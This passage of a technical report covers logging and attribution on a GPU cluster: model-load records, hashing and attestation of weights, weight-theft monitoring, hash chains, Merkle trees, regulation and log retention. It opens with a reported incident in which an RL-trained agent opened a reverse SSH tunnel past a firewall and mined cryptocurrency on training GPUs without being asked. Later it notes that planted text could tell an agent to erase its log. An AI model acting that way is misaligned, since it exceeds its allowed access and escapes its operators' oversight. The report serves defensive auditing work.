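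The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and with the training traces, which record each episode. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent had called tools and executed code. They found in the model logs for those episodes that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Because this kind of tunnel starts inside the network, a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it, and someone outside can send commands back through it. The agent had also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although the task prompts hadn't asked for the tunnel or the mining.

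| Record | What it contributed | What would have been unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | The suspicious traffic, its time and the servers it came from | Possibly the whole incident, since the training results had given no warning |
| System telemetry | Activity on the servers at the time of the alerts | Whether the servers' own activity fitted the alerts |
| Training traces | The episodes that were running | Which of the agent's attempts to examine |
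| Model logs | The tool calls and code that the agent had started | Whether the agent or an intruder was responsible |

The scheduler's records would probably have been little help, because the submitting account and the paying team were presumably the usual ones for a training job, and the GPUs were already assigned to it. The mining was unusual because, as far as the paper shows, nobody had asked for it.

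The evidence that the agent issued the commands is fairly strong, but the paper leaves out much that an outside investigator would want. It does not give the date of the incident, the number of episodes involved, the GPU-hours and money lost, or how close in time an alert and an episode had to be to count as a match.

The most important detail the researchers omit is where the agent got the outside address for the tunnel. They conclude that the behaviour emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning. But if the address came from a file or downloaded package that the agent read during the task, whoever planted it there could have been instructing the agent, even though the prompts didn't mention a tunnel.

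Later accounts added details of uncertain origin. SC Media placed the alerts between 3 and 7 March, although the paper gives no date. The paper came out a little over two months before Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* on 7 March 2026, so SC Media's dates fit the news coverage better than the incident.

### Errors in matching logs by time

Computer clocks drift apart unless software keeps correcting them, and a difference of a few seconds can make logs show events in the wrong order. In Zhao's example, a person approves an email at 10:02:11, the agent sends it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, its log would put the delivery at 10:02:10, before the approval, and a legitimate email would look like a violation. On a cluster, where one user's job may start on a GPU seconds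 after another's has finished, the same error could put the blame on the wrong user.

A site should therefore synchronise its clocks and allow for the error that remains. If the clocks may disagree by up to *e* seconds, an alert at time *t* could belong to any job for which:

start − *e* ≤ *t* ≤ end + *e*

Time zones can cause a much larger error. The times in the example Slurm record have no time zone, so an investigator who compares them with a log in UTC could misjudge the time between events by hours.

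Even with perfect clocks, many jobs run at once. If the jobs on the example cluster last three hours on average, the number running at any moment is:

2,000 jobs ÷ 24 hours × 3 hours = 250 jobs

An alert that gives only a time could come from any of the 250 jobs. If it also identifies the node, at most eight jobs remain, assuming each has at least one GPU to itself. But many networks hide their machines behind a single outside address, so a firewall beyond that point can't identify the node. The problem could have been worse at Alibaba, whose sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, but the paper doesn't say how many were running when the alerts came.

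Repeated matches are better evidence than a single one, but they can still be coincidence. Suppose alerts occur at random times and a user has jobs running for a fraction *p* of the day. The chance that *k* alerts all fall while that user's jobs are running is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For someone active half the time, the chance of matching five alerts is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If an investigator checks 40 such users, all innocent, the chance that at least one of them matches all five is about 72%.

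The calculation also applies to the ROME evidence. If an agent is running code 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five alerts at random times will all coincide with its activity. The paper doesn't report how often the agent ran code without setting off an alert, so the match in time is hard to assess by itself. The model logs are stronger evidence because they connect the agent's commands to the traffic. Finding the outside address from the firewall's alert in one of the agent's commands would be stronger still, since that match wouldn't depend on the clocks.

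Agents at Harvard issued commands about 20 times as fast as people did, so command speed over a long session is a useful clue to whether a user is an agent or a person. A single action is much less informative. Zheng and colleagues found that agents resubmitted a revised job within ten minutes in 37.5% of cases, against 24.7% for people, which makes a quick resubmission only about 1.5 times as common for an agent.

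Telling one person from another is probably harder. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested whether software could tell if two records came from the same source, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 1.000 for hard drives but only 0.660 for students' clicks on a learning website, and 0.542 when comparing each student with the most similar ones. None of the data came from computing clusters, but the students are the closest comparison to researchers using them. If the manager suspects that someone else used Moreau's account, a job's resemblance to Moreau's usual work should be treated as only weak evidence that Moreau ran it.

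## Recording which model was loaded

The manager also needs to know which model the 64-GPU job run from Moreau's account worked on. Slurm's record doesn't show that, and the right log to check depends on what "loading a model" means, since people use the phrase for at least five different events.

| Event | What happens | Where it can leave a record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weight files | A program opens the files on shared storage | The file system's access log, or auditd on the node |
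| Downloading from a model registry | A program fetches the files from a service that stores and distributes models | The registry's access log and the site's network logs |
| Copying weights into GPU memory | A program moves the numbers onto the chips that will use them | The program's own log, if it keeps one |
| Starting a server | A program that holds a model begins to accept requests | The scheduler's records, the Kubernetes audit log and the server's own log |
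| Calling a hosted model | A program sends a request to a model on another organisation's machines | The provider's logs, and any gateway through which the site sends its calls |

Most of these events can happen without the others. A nightly backup reads every weight file but loads nothing onto a GPU. A server that loaded its model on Friday can answer requests all weekend without opening the files again, so an investigator who searched only the weekend's file reads would miss it. A call to a hosted model uses none of the cluster's GPU-hours and appears only on the provider's bill.

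If a thief used Moreau's password to copy a model, the copy command would leave the same file-access entries as a training job loading that model. The theft would differ from the training job in where the data went next.

Copying the model into GPU memory is the event closest to actual use, but it has the poorest records. The operating system's logs don't identify the model. Telemetry shows the GPUs' memory filling up, but it can't distinguish between models of the same size. Any 1.4-terabyte model spread over 64 GPUs would take about 22 gigabytes on each.

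### What a load record should contain

Seven fields are enough to connect a model to a job and a person. The example below shows them for the weekend's job, with an invented model and digest. A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file.

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | jmoreau, no agent run | The scheduler or submission service |
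| Job | 418207 | The scheduler |
| Digest | sha256:9f3c…a71e | A hash of the weights |
| Source | /models/base-700b | The program that loads the weights |
| Destination | node[017-024], 64 GPUs | The scheduler and the loading program |
| Time | 2026-11-21T22:16:43+00:00 | The node's clock, with its time zone |
| Purpose | Fine-tuning for the support-chat project | The user |

The recorded destination shows whether a model was loaded for use or copied. Users can fake the stated purpose as easily as a project tag, but the manager can compare it with the project's approved work. The site should also log refused requests, since someone who tries several models without permission may be looking for one to steal.

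A training script, like an agent, shouldn't keep the only log of what it does. It is safer to load models through a service with its own account, the only one allowed to read the weight files. The service looks up the job, hashes the weights, writes the record and passes the weights on. Users can't skip it because they can't open the files. But once the weights are in the job's memory, the job's program can send them elsewhere, and the load record won't show it.

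### Names, digests and parent models

A path such as /models/base-700b is a poor identifier because an administrator can replace the files behind it. Logs for jobs run before and after the change would then show the same path for different models. A digest, which is a hash of a file's contents, identifies the exact bytes. For a model stored in many files, the site can hash each file, list the digests in a fixed order and hash the list.

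Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a digest identifies a file but does not guarantee anything about how its contents behave. A digest also does not show how similar two files are. If a thief changes a single number in a stolen model, the new digest will be unrelated to the old one, and a search for the original digest will not find the copy.

Ordinary work changes digests too, so each derived model needs a record of its parents.

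| Change | What the new model's record should include |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on new data | The digest of the original model, the training data and the settings |
| Adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights | The digests of both the original model and the adapter |
| Merging models | The digest of every model in the merge and the method |
| Compression, such as storing each number in fewer bits | The digest of the original and the compression method |
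| Re-splitting the same weights into different files | The digest of the original and a note that the numbers are unchanged |

Adapters are easy to record incorrectly. If the record lists only the base model, two jobs with different adapters will appear to have used the same model, although the adapters may make the model behave very differently in each job.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose storing these relationships as a graph, which suits merges because a merged model has several parents. They also propose hashing a model's components separately, so that a site has to recompute only the affected digests after a small change. Separate digests for each layer can also help investigators trace a model to its parent. Fine-tuning often leaves some layers untouched, and their digests would still match the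 parent's even if nobody had recorded the relationship. A thief could defeat this check too, by making a tiny change to every layer.

### The cost of hashing

Suppose the weekend's job loaded a model with 700 billion two-byte parameters, and one processor could hash two gigabytes a second.

- 700 billion × 2 bytes = 1.4 terabytes
- 1.4 terabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes per second = 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes
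- 700 seconds ÷ 64 parallel streams = about 11 seconds

If all 64 GPUs waited 12 minutes for the result, the delay would use 12.4 GPU-hours and cost about $37, or 2% of the job's $1,920. Hashing in 64 parallel streams would cut that to less than a dollar, but the storage would have to deliver 128 gigabytes a second to keep them busy. The site would also have to hash 64 pieces separately and then combine their digests, because each step of an ordinary SHA-256 calculation depends on the previous one and can't run in parallel with it.

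Two gigabytes a second is a reasonable planning figure for hashing, but real software can be slower. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, took about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model, or roughly 0.55 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the large model would take 42 minutes to hash in one stream and 40 seconds in 64 streams.

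The delay is easy to accept for a ten-hour job but not for a one-minute test that loads a 15-gigabyte model. For small jobs, a site could hash each model once and reuse the hash. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored hash becomes wrong if someone later changes the weights, so reusing hashes works best when the files are on storage that users can't write to.

### Hashing on the GPU

In a conventional check, the CPU reads the weights into its own memory, hashes them and copies them to the GPU. Nvidia's GPUDirect Storage moves the weights straight from storage to GPU memory, so a program on the CPU has no copy to hash. The program could read the files a second time, but that would lose the time saved, and the files might have changed between the two reads.

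Even without GPUDirect, an attacker may be able to alter the weights after the CPU has checked them and before the GPU uses them. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, address both problems by hashing the weights after they arrive in GPU memory.

1. The program loads the model, which usually leaves its layers scattered around the GPU's memory. Sentry makes a table of where each layer is.
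2. Thousands of GPU threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes.
3. The GPU hashes the resulting digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one digest remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.
4. Sentry compares the result with a digest that the model's provider has signed.

On an Nvidia RTX A6000, this method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, with the largest gain for the SHA-3 algorithm. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, at most about 52 times on an A100, because CPUs have special instructions for it. Signing a digest took about 9 milliseconds. Hashing the layers in place needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for the largest model, compared with 8.6 gigabytes when the layers were first copied together.

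These results are encouraging, but the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, less than 1/400 as many as the 700-billion-parameter example. Gan and Ghodsi also ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through CPU memory, so they did not measure loading and checking over a direct path.

Sentry's digest will not match an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, because it combines many block digests and covers the numbers in memory without the file's headers. A load record should therefore state how the digest was computed as well as the digest itself. More seriously, Sentry assumes that whoever runs the check is honest, so an intruder who controls the node could load one model and report the digest of another.

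Spoczynski and Melara want to close that gap by putting the GPU and the hashing software inside a hardware-protected area. They describe GPU hashing that would cut the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. But the hardware protection depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which they treat as a future capability.

Their sample code can also easily reintroduce the original problem. The PyTorch example reads and hashes the model file, then loads it from disk again. If an attacker swapped the file between the two reads, the program would record the digest of one model and run another. Their method for models too large for the GPU has a similar weakness. It loads each piece, hashes it and frees the memory, so the program must load the piece again before using it.

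### Attestation step by step

A digest in a log is only as trustworthy as the software that wrote it. Attestation adds a hardware-signed record of which software or data a machine has loaded. It usually relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the computer, including the owner's operating system.

PAL\*M, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, combines such a machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU.

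1. When the virtual machine starts, a trusted Intel component called the TDX module hashes the machine's software image.
2. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and sends a challenge value so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
3. Software in the virtual machine reads the model and other inputs into protected memory and hashes them.
4. The virtual machine runs the operation on the GPU and hashes the output. It also collects a signed token about the GPU's firmware, driver and settings.
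5. The processor puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into a report, along with the hash of the virtual machine's own software.
6. Intel's quoting enclave, a small isolated program, checks the report and signs it.
7. A verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hashes with the values it expected.

For fine-tuning, the signed report includes digests of the original model, the training data, the settings and the new model. It therefore records which model the new one was made from, and the researcher can't edit that record without being detected.

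The verifier needs to trust Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and signing keys and the software inside the virtual machine, but not the host's operating system or disks. The virtual machine's software matters because the GPU's token contains no information about the weights. The digest of the weights comes from the CPU side, before the weights cross a protected channel to the GPU.

The cost of PAL\*M depends mainly on how much work follows each hash. These are the times for Llama-3.1-8B, the 15-gigabyte model.

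| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with the data left on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Compression | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| A session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| One question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

PAL\*M can't yet cover a job like the one in the example, because Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in a single GPU's memory and leave proofs of training across many machines to future work. Fast loading may be another obstacle. In *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that the protected mode on GPUs blocked direct memory access by third-party devices. A site might therefore have had to choose between attestation and direct transfers from storage.

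### What a signed digest proves

A server that answers thousands of questions can't hash its model for each one. Imamura describes a server that hashes the weights it loads and includes the digest in its signed evidence. The server's code is public, so a verifier can check that it computes the digest, even though the weights are secret.

Imamura also wants to connect the digest to the model's behaviour. A second protected machine would hash the same weights, test the model's resistance to malicious prompts, for example, and sign the digest together with the score. If the two digests match, the verifier knows that the score belongs to the model on the server. The developer could still run many tests and publish only the good results, so a customer should specify the tests in advance. Imamura's prototype checks Python code on an Intel CPU, and nobody has yet shown the scheme working with model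 weights on a GPU.

A digest taken at start-up also doesn't prove which model answered a question an hour later. An attacker could replace the weights in memory, or the server could hold two models and send the question to the smaller one. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called EVOLVE.

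EVOLVE changes a program during compilation so that a monitor checks almost every write to memory before it happens. The monitor also checks jumps to code whose address the program computes as it runs. Before each request, the monitor records which model the user asked for. If any other code tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and marks the run as invalid. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and the results of its checks into a report, which the hardware signs as in PAL\*M.

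The extra checks raised the average time per request by 7% for decision trees and 113% for small neural networks. The largest model tested was only 29 megabytes. EVOLVE runs only on CPUs, and its monitor can't detect writes that a GPU makes to its own memory. Extending it to GPUs will be hard because Nvidia's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE currently leaves out. So for large language models, the strongest available evidence still covers the weights when they are loaded, but not every later answer.

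The analyses of all three systems exclude physical attacks, which can be cheap. Imamura cites TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping a computer's memory connections with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with those keys could forge the evidence. Attestation is therefore more convincing when a neutral company hosts the machines than when the party under examination does.

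### Monitoring access to weight files

A load record covers approved use, but a company with valuable weights also has to watch for copying. A report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to set out five levels of security for the weights of the most advanced models.

At the fourth level, which is meant to resist state attackers, RAND asks for ongoing checks for intrusion on every device with access to the weights, an advanced programme against insider threats, and regular attempts by the organisation itself to extract the weights, by hand and automatically. Those attempts are a good test of monitoring because if staff copy a model and no alert follows, the logs or the alert rules have a gap.

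The fifth level adds supervision for everyone with physical access. It also requires models to be stored on a completely isolated network, unless they are in public use. Even approved staff should be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND considered this level impossible to reach in 2024.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice. Sending a 1.4-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over three hours, and a simple alarm on outgoing traffic could catch it. But a patient thief could send 14 gigabytes a day for 100 days, or compress the model first, so the site needs to add up each account's transfers over months as well as hours.

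RAND warns that good protection is useless if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere, and every checkpoint from a training job is potentially such a copy. Load records can help find these copies, because a search by digest shows every place from which a job has read the same weights, though it won't find a copy that nobody has loaded.

Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to model weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests interfaces that let people use a model without reading its full weights. That seems better for a shared cluster, where thousands of legitimate file reads would otherwise hide a suspicious one.

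RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing, the technology behind PAL\*M, was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure supported GPUs with this protection by 2026. Companies that sell access to models have been slower to offer it to customers.

### Calls to models hosted elsewhere

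When a researcher calls a hosted model, no weights reach the cluster, so the site has nothing to hash. Its evidence is the model name in the request and whatever the provider records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood in May 2026, and found that the customer's access to records varied.

| Record | Availability |
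|---|---|
| Token counts for each call | The provider returns them with the answer, and the customer can save them |
| Google's Admin Activity log | Always on |
| Google's Data Access log | The customer has to enable it separately |
| Google's log of requests and responses for other companies' models | Works only with a regional endpoint, and writes to the customer's own database |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default |

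Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. Google's defaults could leave a customer with a full history of changes to the account's settings but no record of who called a model. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring log to detect misuse of its service. Some customers arrange for OpenAI to retain no data, which protects privacy but may leave an investigator without the text of a suspicious request.

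A site can reduce its dependence on these settings by sending every call through its own gateway. The gateway can record the user, the job, the model name, the token counts and the provider's request number before passing on the answer. If the gateway also holds the provider's API key, researchers and agents never need a copy.

The gateway won't record calls that a thief makes from elsewhere with a stolen key. Only the provider's logs can show those calls, so an administrator should turn on the optional logs before an incident, especially because some thieves look for accounts where logging is off.

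Even complete logs leave some doubt about which model answered, because a provider can update the model behind a name or send a request to a smaller model. Ansari found that none of the four companies offered attestation through its model interface, and attributed this more to product decisions than to missing technology. The customer can record the model name that the provider returns with each answer, but has to trust that it is correct.

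## Protecting logs from tampering and deciding how long to keep them

The records of the 64-GPU job are good evidence only if whoever ran the job couldn't change them. A thief with Moreau's password could run the job. If the thief also had a cluster administrator's password, they could erase the record of the login, put another name in Slurm's database, or change 64 GPUs to 8, which would cut the charge from $1,920 to $240.

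A site can prevent such changes or set up its logs so that it can detect them later. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines a tamper-evident audit trail as one in which later alterations, deletions and gaps are detectable. Detecting a change doesn't restore the original record. If a check shows that someone altered the job's record, the manager knows not to trust it but still doesn't know who ran the job. A site therefore needs a protected copy of its logs as well as a way to detect changes.

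### Copies that an intruder can't change

The simplest protection is to send each record to a separate system as soon as it is written. If a node copies its log once an hour, an intruder who takes over the node has up to an hour to erase traces of the break-in, compared with only seconds if the node copies continuously. The cluster's credential for the log server should allow adding entries but not changing or deleting them. Otherwise, the intruder could use it to tamper with the copy too.

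NIST's catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, includes several controls that protect logs from tampering. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists them on its *Audit and Accountability* page. One control requires storing audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited. Another requires that system to run a different operating system, so that a single software flaw is less likely to compromise both.

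The log server then becomes a target itself. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to designing logging systems. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the guide calls logging "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection" and warns that a badly designed central store can delay records or strip out their context.

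Write-once storage accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions, either permanently or until a set date. How well it protects logs depends on who can switch it off. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists Linux's append-only file setting among the standard defences for logs, but an administrator of the machine can remove the setting. Amazon's S3 storage service has a stricter option, Object Lock's compliance mode, which stops even the account's owner from deleting a locked file before its set date. NIST's version of the control specifies storage media that block changes and deletions in hardware.

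AI agents often lack even the weaker protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* finds that most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. If Moreau's agent had submitted the job after reading a malicious text, that text could also have included an instruction to remove the evidence from its log.

### Separating the people who run the cluster from those who control its logs

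A copy on another machine gives little protection if the same administrator runs both machines. NIST's catalogue covers this under separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. On the example cluster, the duties could be divided as follows.

| Role | Power over the cluster | Power over the log store |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | Full control | Can send new entries |
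| Log custodian | None | Manages storage, but needs a second person's approval to delete records |
| Investigator | None | Can read and search |

The approval rule should also cover retention settings, because an administrator can destroy records by shortening the retention period from a year to a day.

A small research group that doesn't have enough people for three separate roles could ask the university's security office or another department to hold the second copy. That costs less than hiring a custodian, and a dishonest administrator would then need help from someone outside the group.

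The arrangement doesn't stop a cluster administrator from turning logging off or sending false entries to the log store. If a node normally writes entries every minute, an alert sent when it stops would catch the first problem.

### The hash chain

A hash chain makes changes to stored records detectable. Each entry has a digest computed from its own record and the previous entry's digest. If R is a record, D a digest and H the hash function, the digests in a chain of three entries are D₁ = H(R₁), D₂ = H(R₂, D₁) and D₃ = H(R₃, D₂).

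- D₁ = H(R₁ joined to D₀)
- D₂ = H(R₂ joined to D₁)
- D₃ = H(R₃ joined to D₂)

D₀ is a fixed starting value that everyone knows. D₃ depends on all three records because its input includes D₂, whose input includes D₁. The example below uses invented four-character digests, although a real SHA-256 digest has 64 characters.

| Entry | Record | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jmoreau submits job 418207 | 7c1e |
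| 2 | Job 418207 starts on 64 GPUs | b03a |
| 3 | Job 418207 ends | 52f8 |

Suppose a thief changes entry 2 to 8 GPUs. A checker starts at the top and recomputes each digest. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives 19d4, which doesn't match the stored b03a, so the check fails there.

A more careful thief would also replace b03a with 19d4. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail because its original digest, 52f8, was computed using b03a. If the thief recomputed that digest too, every entry would pass. Anyone who can write to the whole log and knows the hash function can rebuild the chain this way. An ordinary computer could do it in seconds for a log with a million later entries.

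Only a copy of the last digest stored elsewhere can reveal a rebuilt chain. If another department recorded that the chain ended in 52f8 at 9 a.m. on Sunday, the thief's new value won't match it. The outside copy also reveals when someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which the chain alone can't show because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

Each copy of the digest takes only 32 bytes, so a site can make one often. Entries written since the last copy are not protected. If the example cluster exported a digest every hour, an intruder could rewrite the records of about 83 job submissions without causing a mismatch.

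Some researchers have put audit logs on blockchains, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes. A blockchain is a hash chain that many parties keep copies of. A single cluster can get most of the benefit by sending its log's latest digest to one or two parties that its administrators don't control.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect older entries without constant exports by adding a secret key that changes with every entry.

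1. Before logging starts, the machine and a separate trusted computer agree on a first key.
2. For each entry, the machine computes the chain's next digest and then a tag, a value that depends on both the digest and the current key.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key.
4. To check the log, the trusted computer starts from the first key, recreates all the later ones and recomputes the tags.

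An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 500 finds the key for that entry, but can't reverse the hash function to work out key 499 or forge the tags of earlier entries. The intruder can still destroy old entries and write false ones from then on. The protection is useful when a break-in starts with an ordinary account, because the log will probably have recorded the first login before the intruder gained enough control to forge anything.

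### The Merkle tree

Checking a single record in a hash chain is slow. To prove that the oldest record belongs to the chain, a site has to supply everything after it. A Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for model weights, shortens the proof. The log server hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

At 12,000 scheduler messages a day, the example cluster would fill a log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) records in about 87 days. The server needs 20 rounds of pairing to reach the root of a log this size. To prove that the log contains the record of job 418207, the server supplies the record and 20 digests, one for each round. In each round, the checker pairs the supplied digest with the one it already has.

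20 digests × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The checker hashes the record, combines that hash with the 20 digests in order, and compares the final value with a root it obtained earlier. If they match, the record was in the log when the server computed that root. The checker doesn't see the other 1,048,575 records, so a site could show a cloud provider or a court one entry without exposing its other users.

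Crosby and Wallach developed this approach for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, they compared an 800-megabyte proof from a conventional hash chain with a 3-kilobyte proof from their tree. They also showed how a server can prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Without this proof, a server could drop an old record and publish a new root for the remaining records.

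A dishonest server could still show one history to the security team and another to the finance office, each with a valid root. The two groups can catch this by comparing their roots.

Amazon Web Services uses a hash chain in CloudTrail, its log of requests to create, change or use cloud resources. When integrity checking is on, CloudTrail produces a file every hour that lists a SHA-256 digest for each log file from that hour. Each hourly file refers to the one before it, and Amazon signs it with a private key that customers don't have. An attacker with full control of a customer's account could delete these files but couldn't forge replacements. But the customer has to run the check, and CloudTrail doesn't record the jobs that users submit to Slurm on rented machines.

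### False and missing records

A valid digest shows that a record hasn't changed since someone hashed it. If an intruder controls Slurm and makes it write a false number from the start, such as "8 GPUs", the hash chain will preserve that number. The site can detect the error only by comparing the record with a source that the intruder doesn't control, such as power or network measurements.

Hashing doesn't prove that a log is complete. Numbered entries can expose a deletion, but an event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers. Records that Slurm discards during a database failure also leave no gap if they are lost before they join the hash chain. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, earlier research has concentrated on making logs unchangeable. The paper instead examines whether an agent's log stays complete and fast under real load.

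Many sites convert log records to a common format or summarise them on arrival. If a site hashes only the converted version, the digest can't reveal errors that the conversion introduced. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guide warns against keeping only the processed copy long term. It also treats an AI system's output about a log as derived data and asks agencies to keep that output linked to the original record.

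### Binding rules and voluntary standards

US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, adds specific logging duties for civilian agencies. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its logging duties have not yet taken effect. Two voluntary documents focus on AI security. NIST (2026) outlines AI-specific additions to its catalogue, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for heavily protected data centres.

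| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, release 5.2.0 | Binding on US federal agencies, and on others through contracts | Yes, as a computer system |
| Vought's memorandum | Binding on US civilian agencies since May 2026 | Yes, if an agency or its contractor runs it |
| NIST's overlay for high-performance computing | Voluntary, final since May 2026 | Yes |
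| NIST's AI overlays | Voluntary, with final versions planned for 2027 | Mainly the AI system |
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Voluntary draft from March 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, logging for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only the AI system |

A company that follows SP 800-53 may have much weaker logs than the full catalogue of controls suggests. FedRAMP, for example, requires different controls for different classes of cloud service.

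| Control | Where FedRAMP requires it |
|---|---|
| Protect logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Classes B, C and D |
| Let only selected administrators manage logging | Classes C and D |
| Store logs on a physically separate system | Class D |
| Protect logs with cryptography | Class D |
| Write logs to write-once hardware | No class |
| Require two people to approve deletion | No class |

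A Class C service could therefore meet the audit requirements without a hash chain or a separate log server. Buyers who want either should ask for it in the contract. FedRAMP's newer set of security indicators includes an optional one, in *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), for giving staff access to logs only when they need it.

Vought's memorandum goes further on integrity, grading each system from Level 0 to Level 4. Level 3 requires agencies to encrypt logs in transit and in storage and to hash them regularly. Level 4 also requires two approvals before agencies discard old logs. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of the publication of CISA's guide, but Level 4 has no deadline. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the guide's publication date as 20 August 2026, so the Level 3 deadline is 6 July 2027.

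The memorandum excludes national security systems and many military ones. The US Department of Defense has published a guide for its own AI systems that covers the underlying infrastructure as well as the models, but lets each system's owners choose suitable controls (DoD, 2025).

NIST's January outline is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, for example to predict machine failures or screen job applicants. It proposes two audit controls, one on choosing which events to log and one on reviewing the records. It assumes the organisation already meets NIST's moderate baseline, which doesn't require separate log storage or cryptographic protection. NIST has planned another volume for AI developers, which will probably be more relevant to a cluster that trains models.

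The SL5 standard is meant to protect AI data centres against the most capable state attackers, in line with the highest of RAND's five security levels. Version 0.1 has no section on audit controls, and its only direct requirement for logging is one line, under code authentication, that calls for continuous checks of attestation "with tamper-evident logging". The omission is less serious because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on existing high-security baselines, which already include audit controls. Until they do, a data centre can't use the SL5 standard to decide how to protect its logs.

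Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) includes the Article 12 requirement in a checklist for companies that supply hiring software.

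The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The regulation delays the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

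If team C trained a model to rank job applicants, the Act would require the finished hiring system to log its own operation but wouldn't require a log of the 64-GPU training job. The supplier would still have to describe the computing resources used in training, and the cluster's accounting records would be the best source for that. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to secure those models' physical infrastructure. That duty covers the cluster, but the Act doesn't specify any logs for it.

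### How long to keep records

Most of these documents let the organisation decide how long to keep logs. CyberDefenders' *Log Retention* suggests keeping them for the longest of the legal minimum, the time an attacker could realistically stay hidden, and the duration of any legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence for a case).

Some attackers stay hidden much longer than others. CyberDefenders cites a median of 14 days from *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report on intrusions, but about 122 days for espionage. Suppose a spy first logged in with Moreau's password on 24 July, 122 days before the manager noticed the job on 23 November. A site that kept logs for 90 days would have nothing from before 25 August, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the intrusion began then.

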